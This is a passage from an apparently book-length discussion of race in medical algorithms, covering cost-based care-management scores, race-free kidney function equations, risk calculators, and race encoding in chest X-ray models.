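Adding race lowers the Black patient's predicted cost to $8,000 and raises the white patient's to $10,000, which makes the predictions more accurate. If the cut-off is $9,500, the Black patient loses a place in the programme that they would have had under the blind model. In Broward, using sex in the score would have helped women, because the blind score overstated their risk of rearrest. Here the blind score overstates what the hospital will spend on Black patients, so correcting it takes care away from them.

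Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, has this problem on a national scale. It pays private insurers according to a formula that predicts each member's spending from age, sex and diagnoses, but not race. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, tested a close approximation of the formula on 4.4 million people. The approximation overestimated Black patients' spending by an average of $691 a year. Adding race as a predictor would remove the error by reducing payments for Black members.

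In the care management programme, adding race as an input would probably have changed the predictions little in either direction. The algorithm's inputs included past bills, which already reflect how much care a patient tends to get. Corbett-Davies and colleagues built a race-blind cost model from the released data, and it was calibrated across races, so knowing a patient's race would have added little to its predictions.

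*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (Manski, 2021) quotes the playbook's advice to worry about the target first. An algorithm whose target is a biased stand-in will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include", but if the target is right, race and ZIP code may improve the prediction.

### Predicting something else

To test the effect of the target directly, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. They trained each model on the same two thirds of their data and left out race. One of the outcomes, avoidable cost, was spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows results for the top 3% of scores in the remaining third of the data.

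| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts the other two outcomes reasonably well, which helps explain why cost looked like a good substitute for health. But the choice of target nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The 26.7% is a more realistic guide to what retraining can achieve than the 46.5% from the swaps.

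Doctors could have corrected the scores when deciding whom to enrol, but they hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted conditions would have given 26.9%.

After finishing the study, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process, still without race, but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to add further improvements to a later version of the product.

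In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) found the same bias in care management models they trained on spending in a nationally representative US survey.

In the most detailed re-examination, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the commercial score in the released synthetic data into a predicted number of conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, almost exactly the observed 1.36. But it was 0.78 conditions too low for the sickest third, mostly people with high blood pressure and many earlier diagnoses, and too high for everyone else. Overall, it understated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'.

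Part of that racial gap arose because 49% of Black patients were in the sickest third, compared with 33% of white patients, and the score was too low for both races in that third. The rest was a difference between similarly ill Black and white patients. A model trained to predict the number of conditions had no detectable error in any of the groups, so changing the target also helped very sick white patients.

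Software can help compare targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a measure called AEquity and applies it to the same three outcomes, using only 1,024 patient records. AEquity can help a hospital choose the least biased of the outcomes it has recorded, but someone still has to make sure that those outcomes include a good target.

### Changing the inputs or the cut-off

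Removing inputs can reduce the bias even if the target stays the same. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models on the released data to predict future cost, one using everything available, including race, other demographics and past spending, and the other using only current health. At every programme size, selecting patients with the simpler model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year.

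They explain that an input can improve predictions of the recorded outcome while worsening predictions of the true one. They prove that this always happens in a model that is linear in the input if, with the other inputs held equal, the input is positively related to one outcome and negatively related to the other. Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses, but one had much higher bills last year. That patient will probably have higher bills again, though perhaps because of better access to specialists rather than worse health. Leaving out past bills forces the model to rely on the diagnoses. This is a useful fallback for a hospital that has no measure of health to train on, but a hospital that has one can predict it directly.

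A lower cut-off for Black patients would also bring more of them into the programme, but it would fail the disparate treatment test and leave the ranking within each race unchanged. A patient who rarely gets to a doctor would still rank below an equally ill patient of the same race who goes often.

Reitsma and colleagues tried adjustments of this sort for Medicare. They estimated that Black members would cost $518 more a year if they had the same access to care as white members of the same age, sex and county with the same number of diagnoses. One method adds that amount to each Black member's prediction and subtracts a little from each white member's. Another changes the formula's weights on diagnoses until the average for each group reaches its target, without using anyone's race to make the prediction. Neither method made the formula noticeably less accurate. Such corrections suit payments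 to insurers, where the aim is to get each group's total right, but they are less useful for finding the sickest individuals.

### Are illness records any better?

Doctors can record diabetes only in patients they see. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) points out that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than white patients with similar health, and that diabetes is more likely to go undiagnosed in patients from racial minorities. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) adds that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can be wrong. A model trained to predict recorded conditions may therefore still underestimate Black patients' needs, much as a model trained on arrests reflects the habits of the police.

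This is a good objection to using the number of conditions as a measure of illness, but it strengthens the original finding. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness than White patients, the real gap at the 97th percentile is wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings are a partial check because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, although patients still have to turn up for them.

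### Reasons to target cost

Some health systems run these programmes partly to save money, so cost is itself something they want to predict. Predicting cost was also normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

But a hospital cannot necessarily save money on an expensive patient. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management raises spending on primary care and help at home, and works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. Total cost therefore looks like the wrong target even for a hospital that wants to save money. Such a hospital has reason to predict avoidable cost instead, which in the experiment also raised the Black share of the top group.

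A harder problem is that the programme may not help the sickest patients most. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much enrolment reduced each patient's chance of having complex medical needs, and found almost no relation between that benefit and the number of conditions the patient already had (a correlation of 0.05). This is weak evidence, because the estimate comes from a simple regression on synthetic data and the hospital had not enrolled people at random. If the estimate is right, a hospital should predict how much enrolment would help each patient, and it would need a trial to measure that.

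## Taking race out of medical risk calculators

Unlike the care management algorithm, many of the formulas that doctors rely on every day used race. Some used it to predict disease. A diabetes calculator, for example, may estimate a higher risk for an Asian patient because Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and weight. Others used race to correct a measurement, such as the estimate of kidney function that laboratories make from a blood test.

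Researchers can check a race correction to a kidney function estimate by measuring kidney function directly in a sample of patients, and a better blood test can make the correction unnecessary. Race is harder to replace in a model that predicts disease, because it often stands in for causes that nobody has recorded.

### The kidney multiplier

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted to a standard body size. Measuring it requires injecting a substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, which is too complicated and expensive for routine use. Laboratories instead estimate GFR from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. A higher level gives a lower estimate, or eGFR.

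The first widely used equation dates from 1999. In the study behind it, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than white participants with the same measured GFR, so the equation raised the estimate for Black patients by 21%. Its 2009 successor, CKD-EPI, named after the research group that developed it, raised their estimate by 15.9%, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (Rungkitwattanakul, Evans and colleagues, 2025).

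The 1999 researchers attributed the difference to Black people having more muscle on average. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call this a misconception with no evidence behind it. The multiplier described the Americans in certain studies, and the pattern does not hold for Black people everywhere. An, Mokwatsi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity*, report that Black participants in an American survey had more creatinine than the other participants (0.97 milligrams per decilitre compared with 0.85). Among healthy young South Africans, Black participants had slightly less than white participants (0.72 compared with 0.76), although their kidneys cleared it at about the same rate.

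The race multiplier mattered most for transplants. An American patient can generally join the waiting list for a kidney once their eGFR falls to 20 or they start dialysis. For a 50-year-old white man with a creatinine level of 3.6, the 2009 equation gives an eGFR of 18.6, so he qualifies. For a Black man of the same age and creatinine level, it multiplies that result by 1.159 to get 21.5, so he can't join until his kidneys get worse. The wait for a kidney averages three to five years, and joining late can delay a transplant further.

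### The 2021 equation

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the multiplier. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it considered accuracy alongside practical matters, such as whether laboratories could run the tests, and the consequences for patients. It recommended that every American laboratory immediately adopt a new CKD-EPI equation without race, which *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives as

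eGFR = 142 × min(C/κ, 1)^α × max(C/κ, 1)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female).

Here C is the creatinine level, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. For the man in the example, C/κ is 4, so the term with α equals 1 and his eGFR is

142 × 4^(−1.2) × 0.9938^50 = 19.7.

He can now join the list whatever his race.

His new result lies between the two old ones because the researchers refitted the whole equation to data on Black and non-Black people together, rather than just deleting the multiplier. The new equation therefore averages over the groups, much as a reoffending score that ignores gender averages over men and women. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues report that the 2009 equation overestimated Black patients' GFR by 3.7 and that the 2021 equation underestimates it by 3.6. For everyone else, the new equation slightly overestimates GFR and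 is less accurate than the old one, according to the review *CYSTATIN C*.

The European federation of clinical laboratories instead still supports the 2009 equation, but without the separate values for Black patients. This preserves accuracy for the majority but leads to a larger underestimate for Black patients. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies, and the largest underestimate it found for Black people, 12.3, came from using the 2009 equation in this way. That figure is based on only 37 potential kidney donors.

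Testing for cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does, avoids most of the problem. Adding it to the race-free equation cuts the underestimate for Black patients from 3.6 to 0.1. In Yan and colleagues' review, equations that used cystatin C alone were off by an average of 0.5 for Black people and 0.1 for others. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR*, also found that a race-free equation with both substances was more accurate, and differed less between groups, than one with either alone.

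HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race* describes a study that replaced race with genetic ancestry in creatinine equations and got similar estimates. The creatinine equations still needed one or the other to be accurate, but with cystatin C the researchers needed neither. Having to choose between a race-blind equation and an accurate one is therefore mostly a result of relying on creatinine, as many laboratories still do. In the American survey data, An and colleagues found that using creatinine alone rather than with cystatin C moved about 25% of Black participants and 13% of the others into a worse stage of kidney disease.

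A lower estimate of kidney function helps a patient who needs a transplant, but it can rule out drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues compared the two equations in 300 Black patients at a diabetes clinic in Washington, D.C. One patient lost eligibility for metformin, the standard first drug for type 2 diabetes. In a simulation of 10,000 similar patients, 196 lost eligibility for metformin, and 117 could no longer start dapagliflozin or finerenone, which slow kidney disease. Most of these patients had nearly normal kidneys, so the losses would probably be larger in a sicker group.

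The estimates can change a lot without changing many diagnoses. Huisman, Vosters and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation*, applied both equations to 21,617 people in Amsterdam. The average eGFR of Ghanaian participants fell from 104 to 93, while that of people without African ancestry rose from 102 to 104. The share of Ghanaians below 60, the usual cut-off for chronic kidney disease, rose from 1.4% to 2.9%. Yet the diagnosis was the same under both equations for about 99% of people in every group. Few people had an eGFR near 60, and doctors also diagnose the disease from protein in the urine, which accounted for most cases and doesn't depend on the equation.

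### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for American transplants, banned all race-based variables from eGFR calculations on 27 July 2022. OPTN (2024) says the ban is meant to make access to transplants fairer for Black patients.

The ban did not help Black patients who had already joined the list later than they should have. In January 2023 OPTN began requiring transplant hospitals to look for these patients and apply for waiting-time credit for them. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations* explains that these patients receive the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral calculation. The hospital has to find an old laboratory result that gives an eGFR above 20 with the multiplier and 20 or lower without it.

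By July 2023, more than 6,100 Black candidates had received a median credit of 1.7 years, according to UNOS's *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities* (2023). The total later passed 21,000 candidates. Particle.news' *OPTN Lookback to Fix Race-Based Kidney Test Boosted Black Transplants* summarises an analysis in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which found that the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings after the policy change, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. The policy created no new kidneys, so other people presumably waited longer, but a small loss spread over a larger group is hard to detect.

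Fewer than a third of eligible candidates got any credit. Obayemi and colleagues looked for the reason at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where 274 Black patients were potentially eligible. The hospital obtained credit for 109 of them, averaging 2.7 years and ranging from one month to 21 years. By July 2024, 27 of the 109 had received a kidney. For another 104 patients, the hospital could find no suitable laboratory result. People who learn of their kidney disease only when they need emergency dialysis have no earlier blood tests to submit, so the policy helps least those who had the least medical care. Obayemi and colleagues note that this kind of late diagnosis is more common among patients from minorities, and suggest that hospitals assign staff to help patients find old results.

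Obayemi and colleagues also say that Black patients now qualify at the same point in their disease as everyone else, but the accuracy figures suggest otherwise. If the creatinine equation slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimates it in others, Black patients now qualify a little earlier, whereas under the old equation they qualified later. A small head start may be justifiable as compensation, though not on grounds of accuracy, because Black patients are less likely than white patients to get onto the list before they need dialysis. Using cystatin C would remove most of the difference.

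### Screening for diabetes

Corbett-Davies and colleagues use diabetes screening to show what can go wrong when a prediction leaves out race. In their survey data, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes, and the gap remains among people of the same age and body mass index. A model that uses only age and body mass index underestimates the risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. At a score of 1.5%, the real risk is about 1% for a white patient and 3% for an Asian patient. A doctor who tests everyone with a score of at least 1.5% in effect applies a threshold of 1% to white patients and 3% to Asian patients.

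Both groups are worse off under the blind rule. A threshold of 1.5% implies that finding one case early justifies about 67 tests. Testing 1,000 Asian patients with a risk of 2.7% would find 27 cases, enough to justify about 1,800 tests, but the blind rule leaves these patients out. It does test white patients with a risk of 1.2%, although testing 1,000 of them finds only 12 cases, enough to justify about 800 tests.

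A clinic that used race to test the same share of each group would make a similar mistake. To test 75% of both groups with accurate scores, it would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Leaving race out of the scores raises the effective threshold for Asian Americans even further, to 3%. The clinic would then probably test a smaller share of Asian Americans than of white Americans, although the disease is more common among Asian Americans.

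The argument for equal false positive rates is also weaker here than in the courts, because a false positive leads to an unnecessary blood test rather than jail.

### Family history that is less reliable for Black patients

Race can also improve a prediction by indicating how reliable another input is. Risk calculators for colorectal cancer use information about whether a close relative has had the disease, but patients don't always know and doctors don't always ask. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know, although they were slightly more likely to develop the cancer within ten years.

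A reported family history raised a white participant's odds of cancer by 74%. For Black participants it made no detectable difference, probably because many who reported no family history did have one. A model that doesn't use race has to give reported family history the same weight for everyone, so it raises the odds by an intermediate 26%.

Zink and colleagues then added race to the model, with a different weight on family history for each group. The table shows the odds from that model relative to those of a white person with no reported family history.

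| | No reported family history | Reported family history |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Black | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The race-blind model had therefore underestimated the risk for Black people with no known family history. When it ranked everyone by risk, 66.1% of the people in the top half were Black. Adding race raised that to 74.4%, so a screening programme that started with the top half would reach more Black patients. Critics of race adjustments often fear that they will lead to fewer Black patients getting care, as they did in kidney care.

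The model still predicted cancer poorly. Its AUC rose only from 60.6% to 61.3%, and most of that improvement came from comparing people of different races, since the AUC within each group hardly changed. Faulty records may not be the only cause, because Black Americans have higher rates of colorectal cancer for several reasons, including less access to screening. But the pattern held after Zink and colleagues accounted for education, income and insurance. As with creatinine, better information would reduce the need for race, though a clinic can order a cystatin C test more easily than it can get an accurate family history.

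### Cancer that returns after surgery

The results are less clear for patients who have already had colorectal cancer. Doctors want to know whose cancer is likely to return so they can follow those patients more closely. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, used the records of 4,230 patients who had surgery in a Southern Californian health system. Within three years, the cancer returned in 9.5% of white patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

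The study compared four models. The first left out race and ethnicity. The second included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer. The third let the effect of every predictor vary by group, and the fourth was a set of separate models, one for each group. The third and fourth ranked patients less well than the first, probably because the smaller groups had too few patients to learn from.

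The useful comparison is between the blind model and the simplest model that includes race. In the table, patients with a predicted risk above 5% would get intensive follow-up. Net benefit is a model's benefit minus the burden of unnecessary follow-up, as a percentage of the greatest possible benefit.

| | False negative rate, blind | False negative rate, with race | False positive rate, blind | False positive rate, with race | Net benefit, blind | Net benefit, with race |
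|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% | 62.7% | 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% | 65.7% | 67.5% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer by several measures. Calibration improved for Black patients, and the gap between the best and worst false negative rates narrowed from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points. But the gap in false positive rates widened from 5.6 to 17.8 points, and net benefit fell for white patients, Black patients, and the sample as a whole.

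The rates imply that the race-blind model missed roughly 27 recurrences among the three minority groups and 7 among white patients, while the model with race missed about 18 and 17. Including race reduced misses in the higher-risk groups and increased them among white patients, but the model didn't find more recurrences overall.

Among Black patients, the number of missed recurrences would have changed by about one, while about 47 more patients who stayed free of cancer would have had intensive follow-up. At a 5% cut-off, one missed recurrence counts as much as 19 unnecessary follow-ups, so Black patients were slightly worse off. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have been better than using any of the four models.

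With so few missed recurrences, a handful of patients could change the result for any group. The study shows that a race-blind model can be miscalibrated, but it is weak evidence that adding race would have improved anyone's care.

### Why wrong scores seldom change decisions

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, set out to measure what is lost in practice by leaving race out. The team included Goel, who also worked on the diabetes example. They took three established calculators that use race, assumed their predictions were correct, and averaged them over race to get race-blind scores.

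The race-blind scores were clearly miscalibrated. They underestimated Black patients' risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian patients' risk of breast and lung cancer. Yet nearly everyone got the same recommendation from both versions. In the table, one unit of benefit is the value of treating or screening one person who has the disease or would develop it.

| Decision | Cut-off | Patients with the same recommendation | Benefit of the blind model per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from using race |
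|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.5 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.8 |

The gains are small for two reasons. If someone's risk is 20%, it makes no difference to the decision on statins that the blind model puts it at 16%. A recommendation changes only when the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. And the people whose recommendations change are mostly near the cut-off, which is the level of risk at which treatment does as much harm as good. For a person with risk r and a cut-off t, the right decision is better than the wrong one by only the distance between r and t. The average gain is therefore

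share of people whose decision changes × their average distance from the cut-off.

For statins, 2% of decisions change and the average distance is about one percentage point, so the gain is 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 per 10,000.

Across 100 million adults, though, a gain of 2 per 10,000 equals the benefit of giving statins to 20,000 people who would otherwise develop heart disease. The gain varies by group because the race-blind model mostly reflects the white majority and is least accurate for smaller groups, but no group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the three diseases.

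Including race can matter more when treatment is rationed. Suppose a health system can afford statins only for the quarter of patients with the highest risk, which puts the cut-off at 12%, although treatment is worthwhile at any risk above 7.5%. If including race raises a Black patient's score from 11% to 13%, that patient gets the drug and gains 13 − 7.5 = 5.5 points, instead of the one or so without rationing. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would then gain Black patients about 80 per 10,000, on top of 533 from the race-blind model. Some lower-risk white, Hispanic and Asian patients would lose their places, so the gain across all patients is smaller.

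These results depend on the race-aware calculators being right. If doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group, label bias could make the calculator that includes race worse than the one that omits it. The race-blind versions may also look worse than they need to, because a developer building one would add other predictors to make up for the loss of race.

### Heart risk without race

PREVENT, the American Heart Association's set of equations for cardiovascular risk, takes that approach. It replaces a 2013 calculator that used the patient's race and was based on studies that enrolled people between 1968 and 1990. In March 2026 the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology adopted PREVENT in their guidelines, as the physician LaShyra Nolen describes in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*. The new equations use data on about 6 million patients,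 cover ages 30 to 79 and account for kidney health and ZIP code.

Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Practice*, tested PREVENT on patients at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, 127,151 with complete records and 406,230 with some data missing. They compared predicted and actual cardiovascular disease over five years, overall and by demographic and socioeconomic group. PREVENT ranked patients well and performed consistently across the groups, though it modestly underestimated risk. These results are encouraging, but they come from one health system, and five years is short for equations that also predict risk over 10 and 30 years.

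Nolen writes that the science became more accurate once race was removed. The comparison can't show that removing race was the reason, because PREVENT also has newer data, far more patients and additional predictors. Adding race to it might improve it further or make no difference. PREVENT does show that a blind calculator need not be worse if its developers find better information.

ZIP code is also a proxy for race, as it was in lending, so using it might fail a stricter version of the disparate treatment test. But a lender that uses ZIP codes refuses people in poor districts when their risk scores are high, while a doctor who uses them offers more of those people preventive treatment.

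### Reasons for removing race, and replies

Race is a poor scientific category. The old heart calculator required doctors to choose between "Black, White, or other", and Nolen describes having to ask or guess. Under the old kidney equation, the eGFR of a person with one Black parent and one white parent could differ by 16% depending on which box someone ticked. Carefully recording how patients describe themselves would reduce such errors, but a yes-or-no multiplier still wouldn't suit people of mixed ancestry.

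A more serious worry is that using race in a formula leads doctors to believe false biology. The belief about muscle mass lasted for two decades in kidney medicine. Nolen also cites earlier high blood pressure guidelines, which recommended different treatment for Black patients, partly on the theory that retaining salt had helped their ancestors survive the slave trade.

*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a panel of 14 experts, explains that race can be useful in a calculator without causing the outcome, because prediction needs only a stable correlation. Race may reflect poverty, pollution, ancestry or the effects of racism, and the model's weight on it doesn't show which. This is statistically correct, but it doesn't determine how doctors and patients will interpret the question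 on the form. The panel agreed that using race encourages people to think of it as biological, and wanted it limited to cases where leaving it out would harm people of colour.

For decisions that doctor and patient make together, the panel thought using race could be justified if its effect is statistically robust, large enough to matter clinically, and not explained by other information the doctor could obtain. The kidney multiplier fails the third condition wherever cystatin C is available. Using race to predict diabetes risk may meet all three. The panel also wanted doctors to tell patients when a calculator uses race.

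Coots and colleagues' results strengthen the case for removing race in this kind of decision. If using race changes few recommendations and those changes bring little benefit, even modest stigma or mistrust could outweigh it. But their figures cover three diseases, and the diabetes example suggests larger errors near the cut-off, since an Asian patient could have almost twice the threshold risk and still go untested. A hospital that wants to drop race should count how many decisions would change and by how much, instead of relying on calibration plots alone.

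Rationing is harder because patients want a high score rather than the most accurate one. Ladin and colleagues' panel held that accuracy in this setting serves efficiency but doesn't guarantee a fair distribution, which needs a separate decision. Removing race can also help or hurt the same group, depending on the formula. It moved Black patients up the queue for kidneys but would move them down in the simulation of scarce statins.

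An accurate calculator can also mislead if it predicts the wrong outcome. Coots and colleagues point out that Black women in the United States get breast cancer less often than white women but die from it at a 40% higher rate. A calculator that correctly predicts who will get the disease would give Black women lower scores, and so less preventive treatment, even though the disease is more dangerous for them. Including or removing race does not fix this, because the calculator would still predict only who gets the disease.

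Old corrections can also survive in the data. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) warn in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* that models may learn from variables already adjusted for race. A hospital's records from before 2021, for instance, contain eGFR values that the laboratory multiplied by 1.159 for Black patients. If the hospital deletes the race column and trains a model on those values, the model can't distinguish the inflated ones from the rest and will overestimate Black patients' kidney function. The remedy is to recalculate every value from the original creatinine result. The hospital needs to know which patients the laboratory recorded as Black only if that result is missing.

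## Chest X-rays from which a model can read race

A model can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray. A hospital can recalculate an old eGFR without its race correction, but an X-ray has no such correction to remove and no race column to delete. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays. The AUC was between 91% and 99%, including on images from hospitals whose data was not used in training. Radiologists had generally thought the task almost impossible.

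The team could not find an explanation for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 55%, and age, sex, disease and build together reached 65%. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

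Part of the signal may come from how staff take the X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that the angle of the view contributes a lot. Race is harder to read from heart ultrasound, where *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that accuracy did not carry over well between institutions. But no reasonable amount of blurring, noise or masking removed the signal from X-rays, so anyone who wants a race-blind X-ray model has to remove race inside the network.

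### What a network extracts from an image

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe the usual design of these models. Most of the network's layers, called the backbone, turn the image X into a list of numbers called the learned representation, Z = g(X). A final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk score, S = h(Z). Training sets both parts, so nobody decides what each number stands for, and there is no single number for race that a developer could delete.

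To test whether Z contains information about race, researchers freeze the backbone and train a new final layer, called a probe, to predict race from Z. An AUC near 50% means the probe does no better than chance. If the AUC is near 100%, race is easy to predict from Z, and researchers say that Z encodes it.

A network can encode race without using it. Suppose Z consists of two numbers, u and v. If the disease score depends only on u + v and race depends only on u − v, a probe could read race perfectly from Z even though the score doesn't use it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested for this in six networks. They removed the part of Z that a trait could predict linearly, retrained the final layer and measured how much worse it became at detecting ten X-ray findings. Race was readable with an AUC of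 83%, and removing it lowered detection AUC by only 0.15 percentage points. Removing heart failure, which was harder to read at 77%, lowered it by 1.8 points. The test covers only linear use, however, and a more flexible probe could still read race with an AUC of 91% after the removal.

### Two ways to remove group information

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which tries to guess each patient's group from Z. Training then adjusts the backbone to minimise

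disease error − λ · adversary's error,

where λ sets how much the second term counts. The backbone changes in whatever way improves the diagnosis or makes the adversary's guesses worse, while the adversary keeps learning too. If the adversary ends up guessing at random, that shows only that this adversary failed. A stronger one might succeed.

Distribution matching does without an adversary and penalises differences between the groups directly:

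disease error + λ · distance between the groups' distributions of Z.

If the distance reaches zero, no probe of any kind can beat chance.

Both methods have two versions. The first, called overall independence here, makes Z independent of group among all patients. The second, independence within outcomes, makes Z independent of group among patients with the disease, and separately among those without it. This second version allows the groups to have different rates of disease.

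### Shortcuts and new hospitals

The main reason to remove group information is to keep a model from using shortcuts, which are correlations in the training data with no clinical basis. In the Boston X-rays that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of white patients' scans showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 16% of Black patients' scans. A network could become more accurate on these data by lowering the score of any image that resembles a Black patient's. It would then miss more Black patients whose signs of fluid are faint. At a hospital where fluid is equally common in both groups, the lower scores would be wrong.

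Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for such effects in 3,456 networks trained on X-rays from the same Boston hospital. Each network either detected one of three conditions or judged whether an X-ray was free of disease. The researchers compared how often the networks missed disease in different groups, and found gaps of up to 30 percentage points between young and old patients. Gaps between groups were usually larger in networks whose representations revealed more about which group a patient belonged to. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks that identified healthy patients, and 0.71 for race in networks that detected fluid around the lungs.

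Adversarial training narrowed these gaps at the original hospital with little loss of AUC. But among networks trained to identify healthy patients, those with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, as one would expect from the impossibility theorems.

Equal error rates in Boston also did not reliably mean equal error rates elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Across 16 combinations of task and trait, the correlation between the gap in error rates in Boston and the gap elsewhere was as high as 0.98, but it was negative in five combinations and weak in three more. Another network, trained on Californian X-rays, classified sick men and sick women as healthy equally often. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

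The results at new hospitals strongly favour removal. Gaps there were smaller on average when Yang and colleagues chose the networks whose representations contained the least information about group than when they chose the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston. Of the six training methods they compared, adversarial training gave the smallest average gaps at new hospitals. These results make sense if the networks had been relying on correlations specific to Boston.

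### What complete removal forces

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that complete removal is nevertheless the wrong goal. They start with what each kind of independence implies for decisions.

Suppose that Z has the same distribution in groups *a* and *b*. The decision depends only on Z, so there is some set R of representations that the model flags. Then

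Pr(D = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Z ∈ R | A = a) = Pr(Z ∈ R | A = b) = Pr(D = 1 | A = b).

The first and last steps restate what flagging means, and the middle step holds because the two distributions are the same. Overall independence therefore implies demographic parity at every shared cut-off, meaning that both groups are flagged equally often.

For independence within outcomes, the same steps apply to people with the same outcome y:

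Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Pr(Z ∈ R | Y = y, A = a) = Pr(Z ∈ R | Y = y, A = b) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b).

Equalized odds requires the groups to have equal false positive rates (y = 0) and equal false negative rates (y = 1). The second condition means that the model flags the same share of sick patients in each group.

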